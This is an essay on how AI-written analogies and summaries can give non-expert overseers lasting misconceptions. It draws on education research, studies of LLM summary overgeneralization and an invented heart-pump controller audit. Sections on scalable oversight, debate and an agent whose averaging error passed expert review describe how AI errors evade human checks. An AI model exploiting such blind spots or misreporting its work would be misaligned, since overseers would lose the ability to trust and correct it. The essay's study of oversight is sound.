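# AI simplifications that give human overseers lasting misconceptions

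## How non-experts oversee AI through its explanations

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, a person called the overseer must approve, reject or correct what an AI system produces. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) summarizes Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act as requiring people to oversee high-risk systems and to be able to detect and address anomalies in them. Deployment guidelines commonly call for a qualified person to check an output before it takes effect. Overseers are often not experts in the subject. For example, a manager may sign off on software that an AI wrote, or an official may approve a forecast that nobody in the office could have produced. These overseers need someone to explain the work to them, and the AI system that produced it can also provide the explanation.

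An explanation that a non-expert can follow is nearly always a simplification, meaning it leaves out or replaces part of the truth. Most people learn technical subjects this way, and an overseer who gets no simplification may have no basis for a judgement. But education research has found that simple models and analogies can leave learners, including medical students, with misconceptions, which are wrong beliefs that they then reason from and that sometimes survive later teaching. Anyone who sets up or judges AI oversight therefore has reason to ask whether overseers form misconceptions in the same way, and whether this makes them worse at catching errors.

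### Why overseers depend on the AI's own account

AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems in theoretical computer science without understanding the problem or the area, according to *Explaining the New Policies* from STOC, one of the field's leading conferences. Such an author is in an overseer's position, answering for mathematics that a machine produced and that the author may not understand. Under its new rules for 2027, STOC limits each author to five submissions, publishes the submissions with the authors' names, and lets authors and reviewers use language models if they disclose it.

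STOC also requires a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the result. Its *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with the slides but not an AI presenter, and they let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits. The committee thus asks for separate evidence that the proof is correct and that a person understands it. It describes the rules as experiments. The load on reviewers has grown from about 800 submissions for each of the 2025 and 2026 conferences to the 1,665 that STOC lists for 2027.

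A reviewer at STOC can read the proof, but most overseers can't check the AI's work so directly. People want AI help most where expert judgement is scarce, yet they need expert judgement to know whether the AI is reliable there. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) call this a dependency trap in *Confirmation bias*. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outscored both unaided people and the chatbot alone. On the factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that participants relied on their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise deferred to the model, without checking its claims. That strategy produces good scores as long as people know some things that the model does not, but the advantage shrinks as models improve.

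Reading everything an AI system did is rarely practical. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe five cooperating AI agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a quiz question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words. Errors may also become harder to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback pushes AI-written research towards looking correct to human judges, and that AI errors may not resemble the human errors that reviewers know how to look for. This is a prediction, and the paper grants that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

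Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI advisers argue before a judge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the judge assesses the arguments rather than the task itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight methods in production.

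### What an overseer needs

According to Passi and Singh, effective oversight of AI agents requires four things: adequate knowledge of what the system can do and where it fails, sufficient observation of its steps as well as its results, meaningful control over what it may do, and the ability to intervene in time when something goes wrong. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button doesn't help an overseer who cannot tell when to press it. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done, and in the products that Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly supplied intervention and some control but neglected knowledge and observation.

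In their fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory, scientists asked an agent to compare how fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's, so the final numbers fell within tolerance. Although the scientists were experts in the field and had the records in front of them, they at first believed that the agent had succeeded. They found the error only when they went back over its steps.

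For novices, the primer instead recommends automated alerts and simplified summaries. It also warns that an agent's own account of why it acted is a poor, and possibly harmful, substitute for a reliable audit. Both pieces of advice are reasonable, but they are in tension. A novice cannot use a raw log, so somebody has to write the summary, and if the AI writes it, the overseer's knowledge and observations both come from the system under review.

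The four-part list is one proposal, and other researchers would divide the subject differently. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), human oversight still lacks a common foundation, with unclear roles and poorly defined architectures. The list is useful here mainly because it makes knowledge a precondition of everything the overseer does.

### An invented example: the pump and the pipes

A hospital plans to use a new controller for its heart-assist pumps, which help a weak heart push blood around the body. An AI system has written the rules the controller uses to set the pump's speed, and a board member trained as an accountant must approve them. The AI explains its rules by comparing blood vessels to the pipes in a house, where a narrow pipe resists the flow more than a wide one and a blockage raises the pressure behind it.

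For much of the job the comparison works. With it the board member could spot a rule that keeps the pump at full speed against a blocked outlet, a rule that would otherwise have been a meaningless line of symbols. But another of the rules is faulty because it ignores that vessels stretch. It raises the pump's speed whenever the pressure is below target and checks again a moment later. In rigid pipes the pressure would respond almost at once. Blood vessels first widen and take up some of the extra blood, so the pressure rises late. The controller treats the delay as a sign that the pump is still too slow, speeds it up again, and overshoots. Nothing about household pipes would lead the board member to expect this. (The hospital, the controller and the rule are all made up, and the physiology is itself simplified.)

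### Explaining the subject and explaining the system

An explanation can be accurate about its subject and misleading about the AI system, or the reverse. The pipe comparison explains blood flow but not how the AI arrived at its rules. If the AI adapted the faulty rule from a controller for industrial water pumps, disclosing this would put the board member on guard, though it would teach them nothing about blood. The AI could also explain circulation flawlessly and leave out where the rule came from.

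People can mistake an AI's explanation of its answer for an account of how it reached that answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study in which people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine participants thought its answers included a somewhat faithful explanation of how it had reached them, some because the answers cited sources and others because they went step by step. Three participants, all knowledgeable about language models, firmly rejected this idea. The paper also notes that nobody can reliably check whether such an explanation is faithful without access to the system's internals.

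An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what it explains, and its plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), argues that language models' explanations of their own decisions are highly plausible but of questionable fidelity. It adds that plausibility depends on the reader, so a layperson may be convinced by a medical explanation full of technical terms when a doctor would notice the flawed reasoning. According to the paper, the most faithful explanations are often the hardest for non-experts to use, but a language model can translate them into something a person can act on, provided somebody verifies the translation.

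For an overseer, understanding the subject usually matters more than understanding the model. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) distinguishes three things that a person might understand: the task, the model, and the model's errors. It describes the task as having a true boundary between cases with different right answers, and the model as having its own boundary. The model makes errors wherever the two differ. A board member who knew exactly what the faulty pump rule does would know the model's boundary. To see that the rule is wrong, they would also have to know how blood vessels behave, which they have so far learned only from the AI.

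### Ignorance, a single error and a misconception

An overseer can miss the faulty rule for different reasons. A board member who doesn't know whether vessels stretch has a gap in their knowledge, and can ask if they notice it. One who misremembers the target pressure has made a single error, which they can fix by checking the specification. One who thinks of vessels as rigid pipes has a misconception, and will use it to work out how fast the pressure should respond, how often the controller may change the speed and what an alarm means. They won't think to ask about these things, because they believe they already know the answers.

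The distinction comes from research on learning. Chi (2013), in *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It*, separates incomplete knowledge, which teaching can fill in, from false beliefs and flawed mental models. A flawed mental model is a set of wrong assumptions that fit together and yield consistent but wrong predictions. About half of the participants in Chi's studies of the circulatory system began with one. They thought the heart oxygenates the blood and pumps it around the body in a single loop, but the heart actually pumps blood to the lungs for oxygen in a separate loop.

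People often correct isolated false beliefs easily. Chi's *Three Types of Conceptual Change* (2008) recounts an experiment in which 12 eighth-grade students held 31 stable false beliefs about circulation, and 71% of these changed to the correct belief after the students read a text that contradicted them. But someone with a coherent wrong model can accept a correct statement without seeing that it conflicts with the model. Students with the single-loop model could read that the right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs and see no conflict, because they assumed that the blood was delivering oxygen there. Similarly, a board member might hear that arteries are elastic, picture a rubber hose that is less likely to burst, and still expect the pressure to respond at once. Five of eight students with the single-loop model did reach the correct one after reading a passage and explaining it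 to themselves. That is a very small group, though, and the students had a text written to teach them, which an overseer may not have.

Some researchers include confidence in the definition of a misconception. Önder Çelikkanlı and Kızılcık (2022) write in *A review of studies about four-tier diagnostic tests in physics education* that people who hold a misconception do not know they are wrong. *New Diagnostic Test Measures Misconceptions*, from NAAEE, an association of environmental educators, describes a test that counts a misconception only when a person gives a wrong answer and a wrong reason and is sure of both. Among 256 trainee teachers who took it, knowledge of atmospheric problems was low while certainty was moderate. Confidence matters for oversight because an overseer who feels sure is less likely to call in an expert.

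### Four links that must all hold

For a simplification to cause the failure that this research gives reason to fear, four things have to be true together:

1. The simplification departs from the truth at a point on which a decision depends. Here, household pipes do not stretch and the faulty rule turns on stretching.
2. The overseer adopts the wrong picture, and does not merely use the comparison while remembering that it is one.
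3. The picture lasts, so that it is still at work when the overseer makes the decision, perhaps after a briefing that mentioned elasticity.
4. The picture makes the overseer miss an error that they would otherwise have caught or passed to someone who could catch it.

Breaking any one of them prevents this failure. The last is easy to take for granted but may not hold, because an accountant with no explanation would probably have missed the faulty rule too. In that case, the pipe explanation did no harm on that rule and some good on the others.

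Language models sometimes produce faulty simplifications. Annotators for *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025) examined a model's analogies for ten concepts and found that all five in biology were sound but three of the five in physics were incorrect. Ten concepts are too few to show reliably how often this happens, and the results don't show whether an overseer's decisions would depend on the faulty parts.

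For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who were reading explanations of an AI model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but when they wanted information it did not contain, they often invented an assumption and reasoned from that. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky because they hide details that readers need to interpret them correctly. The pipe comparison is leaky in this sense, since it does not mention stretching and the board member assumes rigidity unprompted.

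Most of the evidence that misconceptions last comes from classrooms. Xuan and colleagues found that further explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct people's misreadings, but they observed this only within a single interview. In an online study of 316 people, a redesigned chatbot made participants better at recognising unsupported inferences by telling them what the first explanation could not support and then supplying the missing information.

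*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people who agreed with a model and trusted it more detected fewer of the flaws in its chains of reasoning. Causation could run in either direction, because a reader who has missed a flaw has no reason to withhold trust.

Searches of recent preprints have so far found no single study that tests all four links together. The closest is an online study by Xuan and colleagues, which measured how well people understood an explanation and whether they recognised inferences that it could not support. Neither measure shows whether a wrong belief lasts for weeks or causes someone to miss a faulty decision. A journal in education or medicine may have published something closer.

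## Checking an analogy or simple model for what it will teach wrongly

Someone who knows the subject can check where an explanation departs from the truth before any overseer reads it, which is usually the easiest time to prevent a failure like the one with the pump. It helps to know how analogies tend to go wrong, which research on medical students in the 1980s described in detail.

### Eight ways an analogy misleads

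Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988), in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, collected misconceptions that were common among medical students who had already taken courses in the relevant subjects. They found them by giving students open-ended questions to discuss. They had not designed these studies to test analogies, which came up while they were probing other things. Each analogy compared the topic with something more familiar, called the source, that matched it only in part, and the students' understanding had shrunk to what the source covered. Spiro and colleagues call this a reductive analogy, and they distinguish eight ways in which it misleads:

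1. A prominent feature of the source differs from the topic, and learners take over its consequences. Teachers compare blood vessels with rigid household pipes, where narrowness is almost the only thing that opposes the flow. But real vessels stretch, and the heart has to accelerate the blood afresh at every beat, and both of these oppose the flow too. Students either ignored these effects or turned them into kinds of narrowness. For example, they thought that stretchiness matters because a stretched vessel is wider.
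2. The source has nothing that corresponds to an important feature of the topic. Household water arrives at a steady pressure, so students left out what the heart's pulse contributes to blood pressure.
3. Learners export a feature of the source that the topic lacks. A single muscle fibre pulls less hard once it is stretched too far. The Starling curve, which relates how full the heart is to how much it pumps, has no such downward slope in a living heart, but students, physicians and some textbooks gave it one.
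4. An inconspicuous feature of the source has a different value in the topic. Skeletal muscle fibres always work at full activation, so nobody needs to think about activation when explaining them. The activation of heart muscle varies, and students who modelled it on skeletal muscle overlooked this.
5. The comparison describes the surface, and learners supply the cause themselves. Students likened a failing heart to a stretched-out, saggy balloon. Both have grown large, but the students concluded that stretching makes the heart fail, as it does the balloon.
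6. The comparison is at the wrong magnification. Teachers use soap bubbles to show what does not happen in the lungs, where small air sacs don't empty into larger ones as connected bubbles do. The reason is that the lungs secrete an agent that lowers surface tension. To follow this, a student has to think about the fluid inside a bubble's wall, which a picture of whole bubbles doesn't show.
7. A technical term brings its everyday meaning with it. "Compliance" is the term for a vessel's stretchiness. Some students took it to mean that vessels surrender to the onslaught of blood, or that they obey orders from the nervous system.
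8. Loose descriptive language suggests a wrong picture. Teachers often call the period between the heart's contractions "run-off" or "drainage", and students then imagined blood seeping passively along. In fact the stretched arteries recoil and go on pushing it.

Comparing the heart to a single fibre, to skeletal muscle or to a balloon supports the wrong idea that it fails because its fibres have stretched too far. According to Spiro and colleagues, the heart weakens because the mechanisms that activate its muscle break down, and it grows larger in response to failing.

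In the pipe example, the students knew that blood vessels are flexible but still drew conclusions that hold only for rigid pipes. Asking the board member whether arteries stretch would therefore reveal very little. A check has to cover both a feature and what follows from it, such as how soon the pressure responds.

Simple models can also lead to bad practical judgements. Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson (1991), in *Learning, Teaching and Testing for Complex Conceptual Understanding*, quote a student considering a patient with severe vomiting and diarrhoea. Vomiting loses acid and diarrhoea loses bicarbonate, a base, so the student reasoned that it is better to have both at once and keep the balance in the middle. The student had treated acid and base as two ends of a seesaw and forgotten that the patient was losing fluid both ways. This is one student's answer, so it isn't evidence of how often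 such judgements occur.

### Why the students were not suspicious

Some reductive analogies come from teachers who mean them only as an introduction, and others from teachers who share the misconception. Students also invent their own. For example, they mostly came up with the comparison between a muscle fibre and the whole heart by themselves, and gave no sign of finding it controversial.

Spiro and colleagues offer a partial list of reasons why the comparison misled students. The volume of the heart looks like the length of a fibre, and its output looks like the fibre's tension. Both graphs rise and then level off, and each resemblance makes the other seem more significant. People readily assume that a whole behaves like its parts. The comparison also let students reuse an explanation of muscle contraction that they had already learned, and the idea of overstretching seemed to fit the enlarged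 hearts of real patients. Since heart muscle and skeletal muscle share a name, students did not look for the difference in activation that would have shown that the comparison was wrong. Finally, the conclusion seemed certain because so many things supported it.

These reasons are the researchers' interpretation of what students told them. Feltovich and colleagues add that people adopt a misconception more readily and keep it longer when it is easier to think with than the truth, when it fits their intuitions, and when authorities repeat it. Textbook writers and clinical teachers often preferred the overstretching account of heart failure. An overseer with no other source on the subject may give an AI system much the same authority as a textbook.

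However, explanations can also make people feel that they understand less. *Like a coin spinning in the air* reports an experiment in which 1,167 people, representative of the Dutch population, read one of three versions of a news article about a new quantum computer. The article explained a quantum phenomenon with a metaphor, explained it without one, or left it unexplained. Both kinds of explanation lowered readers' ratings of their own comprehension, perhaps by showing them how much there was to understand.

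### What a warning can do

Telling an overseer where an analogy fails may not prevent a lasting misconception. Spiro and colleagues report that students formed misconceptions from analogies even when teachers and textbooks stressed that the analogies were inadequate. Over time, the students tended to remember the core of the analogy and forget the caveat. The researchers think even very detailed warnings are probably not enough by themselves, and propose adding further analogies that correct the first.

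The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. The 1988 report leaves its methods and specific results to other publications. It doesn't report how many students had been warned or how many held each misconception, and it has no comparison group that learned without the analogy. The report gives good reason to think that warnings can fail even with well-taught students, but it can't show that warnings do no good or rule out that students would have understood less without the analogy.

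Gray and Holyoak review later research in *Teaching by Analogy* and are more favourable. They find that analogies usually improve learning, although some studies suggest they can harm less able students. They advise teachers to explain the source of the analogy fully, say which parts correspond, and point out where the comparison fails. A teacher who compares a cell to a restaurant kitchen, for example, could explain that the cooks correspond to the ribosomes, which make proteins, but that kitchens do not reproduce by splitting in two. In one study they describe, high school students learned about the cell through a comparison with a factory. Those who received a picture, a study guide and explicit teaching of the correspondences did better on a test than those who received only the study guide.

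An AI system should be told to explain what each part of an analogy or simple model stands for and where the comparison stops being accurate, which is an easy instruction to give. But it would be unwise to rely on an overseer remembering those limits weeks later, when deciding whether to approve a rule they affect.

### When a simple model does no lasting harm

Physics teachers disagree about a similar case, the Bohr model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus at fixed distances. In the more accurate Schrödinger model, an electron is a cloud of probability spread over a range of distances. Some education researchers want teachers to avoid the Bohr model because they think it stops students from learning the Schrödinger model.

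*Why we should teach the Bohr model and how to teach it* (McKagan, Perkins and Wieman, 2007) examined 591 exam answers from four semesters of a university course that taught both the Bohr and Schrödinger models. When asked to describe a hydrogen atom, 23% of students in the first semester and 29% in the second used the Bohr model alone. The teachers decided that their course had been too disjointed, and began to relate the Schrödinger model to the earlier ones and show why it was an improvement. In the next two semesters, only 13–16% of students used the Bohr model alone, while 76–80% used the Schrödinger model, alone or with others.

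The instructor also changed between the second and third semesters, but students' scores on the multiple-choice questions common to all four exams stayed the same. There was no comparison course without the Bohr model because no instructor would agree to leave it out. McKagan and colleagues conclude that teaching the Bohr model is no obstacle to learning the Schrödinger model, but their results show only that most students can get past it in a well-designed course. About one in seven still had not done so after a semester, and an overseer may have only an afternoon to do it.

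The revised course also told students what replaces the simple model and why, which a caveat does not do. That may be why it worked where Spiro and colleagues saw warnings fail, although nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

The first exam included a follow-up question that students could answer only with the Schrödinger model, and 72% of students used that model in their main answer. When the teachers dropped the follow-up the next semester, the figure fell to 60%. Some students apparently knew both models, and the wording of the exam influenced which one they used. An overseer may likewise know that vessels stretch and still reason as if they were rigid pipes, unless something in the approval form reminds them.

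Spiro and colleagues also write that teachers can and should teach well-structured subjects in much simpler ways, and that it is useful to leave out complications that are not especially important, particularly for learners who will not study the subject further. Most overseers will not, and whether a complication is important depends on what they have to decide.

Experimental evidence also suggests that analogies help with the kind of thinking overseers do. In four experiments, Donnelly and McDaniel (1993), in *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts*, taught scientific concepts either literally or through an analogy. People taught literally did better on questions about basic details, while those taught through an analogy did better on questions that required an inference. In the experiment that examined individual differences, this pattern was strong among science novices. Approving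 a rule that the explanation never mentioned requires an inference, so an accountant on a hospital board may well be better off with an analogy to pipes than with a literal account of the circulation.

### What people infer from flowing water and from crowds

Gentner and Gentner (1983) found, in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, that which inferences people get right about electricity depends on the analogy they use. In a simple circuit, a battery drives the current and a resistor holds it back. Two resistors one after the other let through less current than one, but two side by side let through more, because each offers the current another path. Two batteries one after the other drive more current than one, but two side by side drive the same current as one.

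People who think of electricity as flowing water tend to see two resistors as two obstacles and expect less current however they are arranged. People who think of it as a moving crowd can picture resistors as gates, and see that two gates side by side let more of the crowd through. But the crowd has no good counterpart for a battery. In the water analogy, a battery can be a reservoir. Stacking two reservoirs raises the pressure but placing them side by side does not, and the voltage of batteries behaves the same way.

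Gentner and Gentner first asked 36 high school and college students about such circuits. They analysed the answers of the 15 who used the same picture throughout, leaving out anyone who used the water picture but misunderstood how water behaves. As predicted, the water group did better on batteries and the crowd group did better on resistors. The statistical significance was borderline, as might be expected with so few people.

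In a second experiment, they taught each of 18 people one of the analogies. When two resistors were side by side, people taught the crowd analogy recognised in 93% of their answers that the current would not fall, compared with 63% for people taught the water analogy. Contrary to the prediction about batteries, people taught to think of them as reservoirs did no better with them than the others, and most did not know how two reservoirs behave either. Some may also not have adopted the analogy at all, since they had read only a one-page description of it.

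These experiments are small, but they suggest someone who knows the analogy can predict at least some of the errors people will make with it. They also show that an analogy can convey only what a person already knows about its source. If the board member has wrong ideas about household plumbing, the pipe comparison will pass those on too.

### Auditing an analogy against the overseer's decisions

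Spiro and colleagues drew up two columns for each analogy they examined, one for what it captures and one for what it misses or misleads about. For instance, comparing the inside of a muscle fibre to a rowing crew captures the many small arms that pull back and forth, but it wrongly suggests that they all pull in unison. Their standard was a correct understanding of muscle. An overseer needs only enough understanding to decide well, so an audit for oversight can start from the decisions:

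1. List the decisions that the overseer must make.
2. For each decision, list the properties of the subject on which the right answer depends. Include how things change over time and what affects what.
3. Mark each property as carried, missing or falsified. It is carried if reasoning from the source gives the right answer, missing if the source offers nothing to reason from, and falsified if the source gives a wrong answer.

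Rigid pipes, the fibre's downward slope and the constant activation of skeletal muscle each misrepresent something about the circulation. The absent pulse, the unexplained cause of the balloon's sagging and the unmagnified soap bubble are omissions. To find misleading words, the auditor needs to read the text separately, looking for technical terms with an everyday meaning and casual descriptions such as "drainage".

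For the invented pump controller, part of the audit might look like this:

| The board member must decide whether | This depends on | Pipe comparison |
|---|---|---|
| the pump should slow down when its outlet is blocked | what a blockage does to the pressure behind it | Carried: the pressure rises in both |
| the controller may raise the speed again after a moment | how soon the pressure responds to a change of speed | Falsified: rigid pipes respond almost at once, but vessels stretch first |
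| a blockage alarm should sound when the pressure rises more than the flow | what opposes the flow besides narrowing | Missing: household water flows steadily, so nobody thinks about the effort of accelerating it |
| the pump should speed up whenever the flow falls | where the pump gets its blood | Falsified: a house can draw on the mains, but the pump can only send on blood that has returned to the heart |

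A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the property in the second row affects the faulty rule. Suppose the pressure is 80 units, the target is 90, and each extra unit of flow eventually raises the pressure by one unit. The rule adds 5 units of flow every half-second while the pressure is below the target. In rigid pipes, the pressure would be 85 at the next check and 90 at the one after, so the rule would stop after two increases. If the vessels stretch, the pressure might cover only about 22% of the remaining distance to its eventual level in each half-second. The readings would then be roughly 81, 83, 86, 89 and 92. The rule would stop after five increases, and the pressure would keep rising towards 105 unless another rule slowed the pump.

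The right repair, if any, depends on how a property is marked. If the analogy carries the property, the comparison can stay as it is. If the property is missing, an added sentence may be enough, for example that it takes extra pressure to speed blood up even when nothing is blocked. If the analogy falsifies the property, it leaves a misconception instead of a gap, so it is better to include the consequence in the decision itself. The form could state how long the pressure takes to settle after a change of speed and ask whether the rule waits at least that long. If nobody can state the consequence that plainly, the rule should go to a specialist.

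When there is no time to check every property, the findings of Feltovich and colleagues suggest which to check first. The students they studied made mistakes where a subject involves continual change, simultaneous processes or interacting parts, but the simple picture is static, sequential or made of separate pieces. For example, some students confused the rate of blood flow with the amount of blood present, and concluded that the pressure in the veins rises when the heart pumps more, when it actually falls. The faulty pump rule is an error of this kind because it concerns how the pressure changes over time.

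The overseer can list the decisions but usually needs someone other than the AI system who knows the subject to mark the properties. For a single decision, such as whether a hospital should approve a controller, it would often be better to let that specialist, here a physiologist, decide directly. The audit is worth the trouble when many overseers will use the same explanation or one overseer will use it for months, because the specialist has to do the work only once. The audit will not find a property that nobody listed or a comparison that overseers came up with on their own, and its effect on their decisions is untested.

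### Analogies for AI itself

Overseers also reason about the AI system itself, and popular comparisons are readily available. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how several of them came to be used beyond their original purpose. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of the models' scale, the origins of their training data and the harms of human-like synthetic text. The claim that models stitch words together without reference to meaning was only one part of that critique. "A blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web" compared a language model to an image file that saves space by discarding detail. According to Lin, such phrases mislead when people take them out of context and use them as general accounts of what the systems are. They then become what Spiro and colleagues call reductive analogies.

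Lin argues from examples and published studies, and does not measure how overseers act on these beliefs. But for each misconception, Lin identifies what is true and what mistake the false part leads to, which is most of what an audit needs.

Comparing a language model to a blurry JPEG can help an official decide whether to trust a figure in an AI-written forecast. The model's parameters hold a lossy compression of its training data, so a figure produced from them may be wrong in its details. But the comparison leaves out that many systems also look things up. If the figure came from a current database, that compression is irrelevant, and the official should check the database entry and whether it was the right one to use.

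Comparing a language model to a parrot creates a different problem for a manager who must decide whether an AI system may access the company's servers. The comparison correctly conveys that language models learn by predicting the next piece of text. But a parrot can only talk, whereas software around a language model can treat its text as commands and carry them out. Tools also change what the system can do. Lin cites an early example, GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A manager who thinks of a parrot will probably underestimate both how useful the system is and how much damage it could do.

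Comparisons with a human mind can be just as misleading, often because of a single word. When people hear that a system has "memory", they may assume it will remember a correction as a colleague would. Lin separates three things called memory: the model's parameters, which do not change during use; the text of the current conversation; and any records the product stores outside the model and feeds back in later. An overseer who corrects an error on Monday needs to know which of these holds the correction before relying on it on Friday.

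Another comparison treats a model's safety training as a removable filter over a neutral core. An overseer who accepts it might assume that an update to the model's manners leaves its abilities alone, and approve the update without new tests. In fact, this training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the update could affect its abilities too, and the overseer should have the model tested again.

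Rules written for overseers can contain the same errors. Lin examined what scientific publishers tell authors about AI and found warnings that a model may reproduce long passages from existing sources. Models sometimes do this, but Lin argues that such warnings encourage people to think of a model as a lookup table and distract them from more common problems, such as uncredited paraphrase. An editor who thinks this way might run a submission through a text-matching program, find no copied sentences and approve an article whose argument came from somebody else.

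## Comparing a summary with its source and with the AI's own judgement

Checking an analogy takes someone who knows the subject. But many of the simplifications that overseers read are summaries of documents, and a patient non-specialist can often tell whether a summary claims more than its source. Another check, which works even without a source document, is to ask the AI directly for the judgement the overseer needs and see whether its ordinary explanation conveys the same judgement.

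Suppose the hospital's AI summarises a report on the pump controller. According to the report, the controller kept the pressure within five units of its target in 20 bench tests of an hour each, on a circuit of rigid tubes. The summary reads, "The controller keeps the pressure stable." That doesn't contradict the report, but it leaves out the rigid tubes, the one detail that would have made a physiologist stop. (This report is invented too.)

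### Summaries that are broader than their sources

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of broadening in 4,900 summaries by ten language models. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading journals, half of them medical. The other 600 covered 100 full-length clinical articles. Two researchers coded every source and every summary, and counted a text as generalized if its account of the results did any of the following:

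- It described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective", instead of the people studied.
- It put a result in the present tense, which extends the result beyond the sample.
- It recommended an action.

"The controller keeps the pressure stable" meets the first two criteria, and "hospitals should adopt the controller" would meet the third. In a real example, a trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. This description omits the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and adds a claim of safety that was not in the trial's conclusion.

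Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalized conclusion. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3 70B, so these models overgeneralized by 26, 45 and 69 percentage points. They were the worst of the ten models, with a range of 26–73% across all prompts. The Claude models ranged from −1% to 20%, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

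Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies made the odds of a generalized conclusion 1.9 times as high as with the plain request. DeepSeek's count of generalized summaries rose from 46 to 87. An exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose count fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may have worked like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but did not test this. Lowering the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%.

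Human experts did better than the models. *NEJM Journal Watch* publishes short summaries of clinical research for doctors, and its summaries of the 100 full-length articles were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the three models that summarised the same articles as for the human summaries. The *Journal Watch* writers are specialists writing for specialists, so the comparison may not hold for press officers or journalists.

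These figures probably overstate how many summaries would mislead anyone. The coding is based on grammar, so if a trial found that coffee "did not" cause more irregular heartbeats and the model wrote that it "does not", the summary counts as an overgeneralization. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether other evidence justified a broader claim. But a rule based on grammar is easy to apply, even for someone with no medical knowledge.

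Newer models have replaced all ten in the study, and nobody seems to have repeated it on current ones. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to summaries written today, and Claude's good record in 2025 is no reason to skip the check. A team can apply the study's coding method to whichever model it uses.

### How people read an unquantified claim

Whether a broad claim does harm depends partly on how readers interpret it. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events", which linguists call a generic, could refer to some, most or all patients. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely it applied on a five-point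 scale, from only the people studied to all people. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Psychologists and biomedical researchers interpreted the generics more narrowly than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points. The models' interpretations were broader than laypeople's, by 0.25 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.53 for DeepSeek. Experts in other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, although there were only 39 of them. So an accountant on a hospital board will probably think a generic covers more patients than the specialist who wrote it meant, and a graduate degree in another subject may not prevent this.

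Writing results in the past tense is a common remedy, but it may not be enough. It lowered experts' ratings much more than laypeople's, and laypeople still took past-tense conclusions to apply widely. Stating the limits in the sentence itself is probably safer ("in 20 bench tests with rigid tubes, the controller kept the pressure stable"), though Peters and colleagues did not test this.

They also asked people and ChatGPT-5 which wording would best report a typical finding. Of the people, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, and in one reply it wrote that hedging can "dilute the message" for non-experts. If a model uses generics because they are easier to follow, asking it to simplify for an overseer may well produce more of them.

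An AI system might not be a good checker of the summaries either. The change from generic to past tense lowered the two models' ratings less than laypeople's, if at all, so models like these might not flag the difference. Both models are also older ones.

### Checking for what a summary left out or added

A reader can't tell from a summary's grammar that it has left out the comparison group. For clinical trials, *FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a checklist that covers the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. Two senior medical students scored each item from 1 (missing) to 4 (accurate) in 345 plain-language summaries by three older models. They also scored whether each summary reported the findings correctly.

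One trial compared personalised nutrition advice, which could include a genetic test, with general advice on healthy eating. GPT-4's summary described people with or without a risk gene and left out the general advice. A reader would conclude that knowing about the gene makes no difference to what people eat, without learning what the researchers compared. The same four questions, with small changes, suit the pump report: what circuit, what controller, compared with what, and measured how?

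The students also marked anything the summaries had added. Simplifying often requires additions, such as an explanation of whiplash, that readers can't verify from the source. In 31% of GPT-4's summaries, at least one addition was false or unsupported. For example, its summary of a trial of injections for knee arthritis added advice that morphine could help "granny or grandpa". Alpaca, which mostly copied from the abstracts, made such additions in only 7% of its summaries and scored higher on accuracy, but its summaries were much harder to read. An overseer who asks for simpler language should therefore expect more additions to check.

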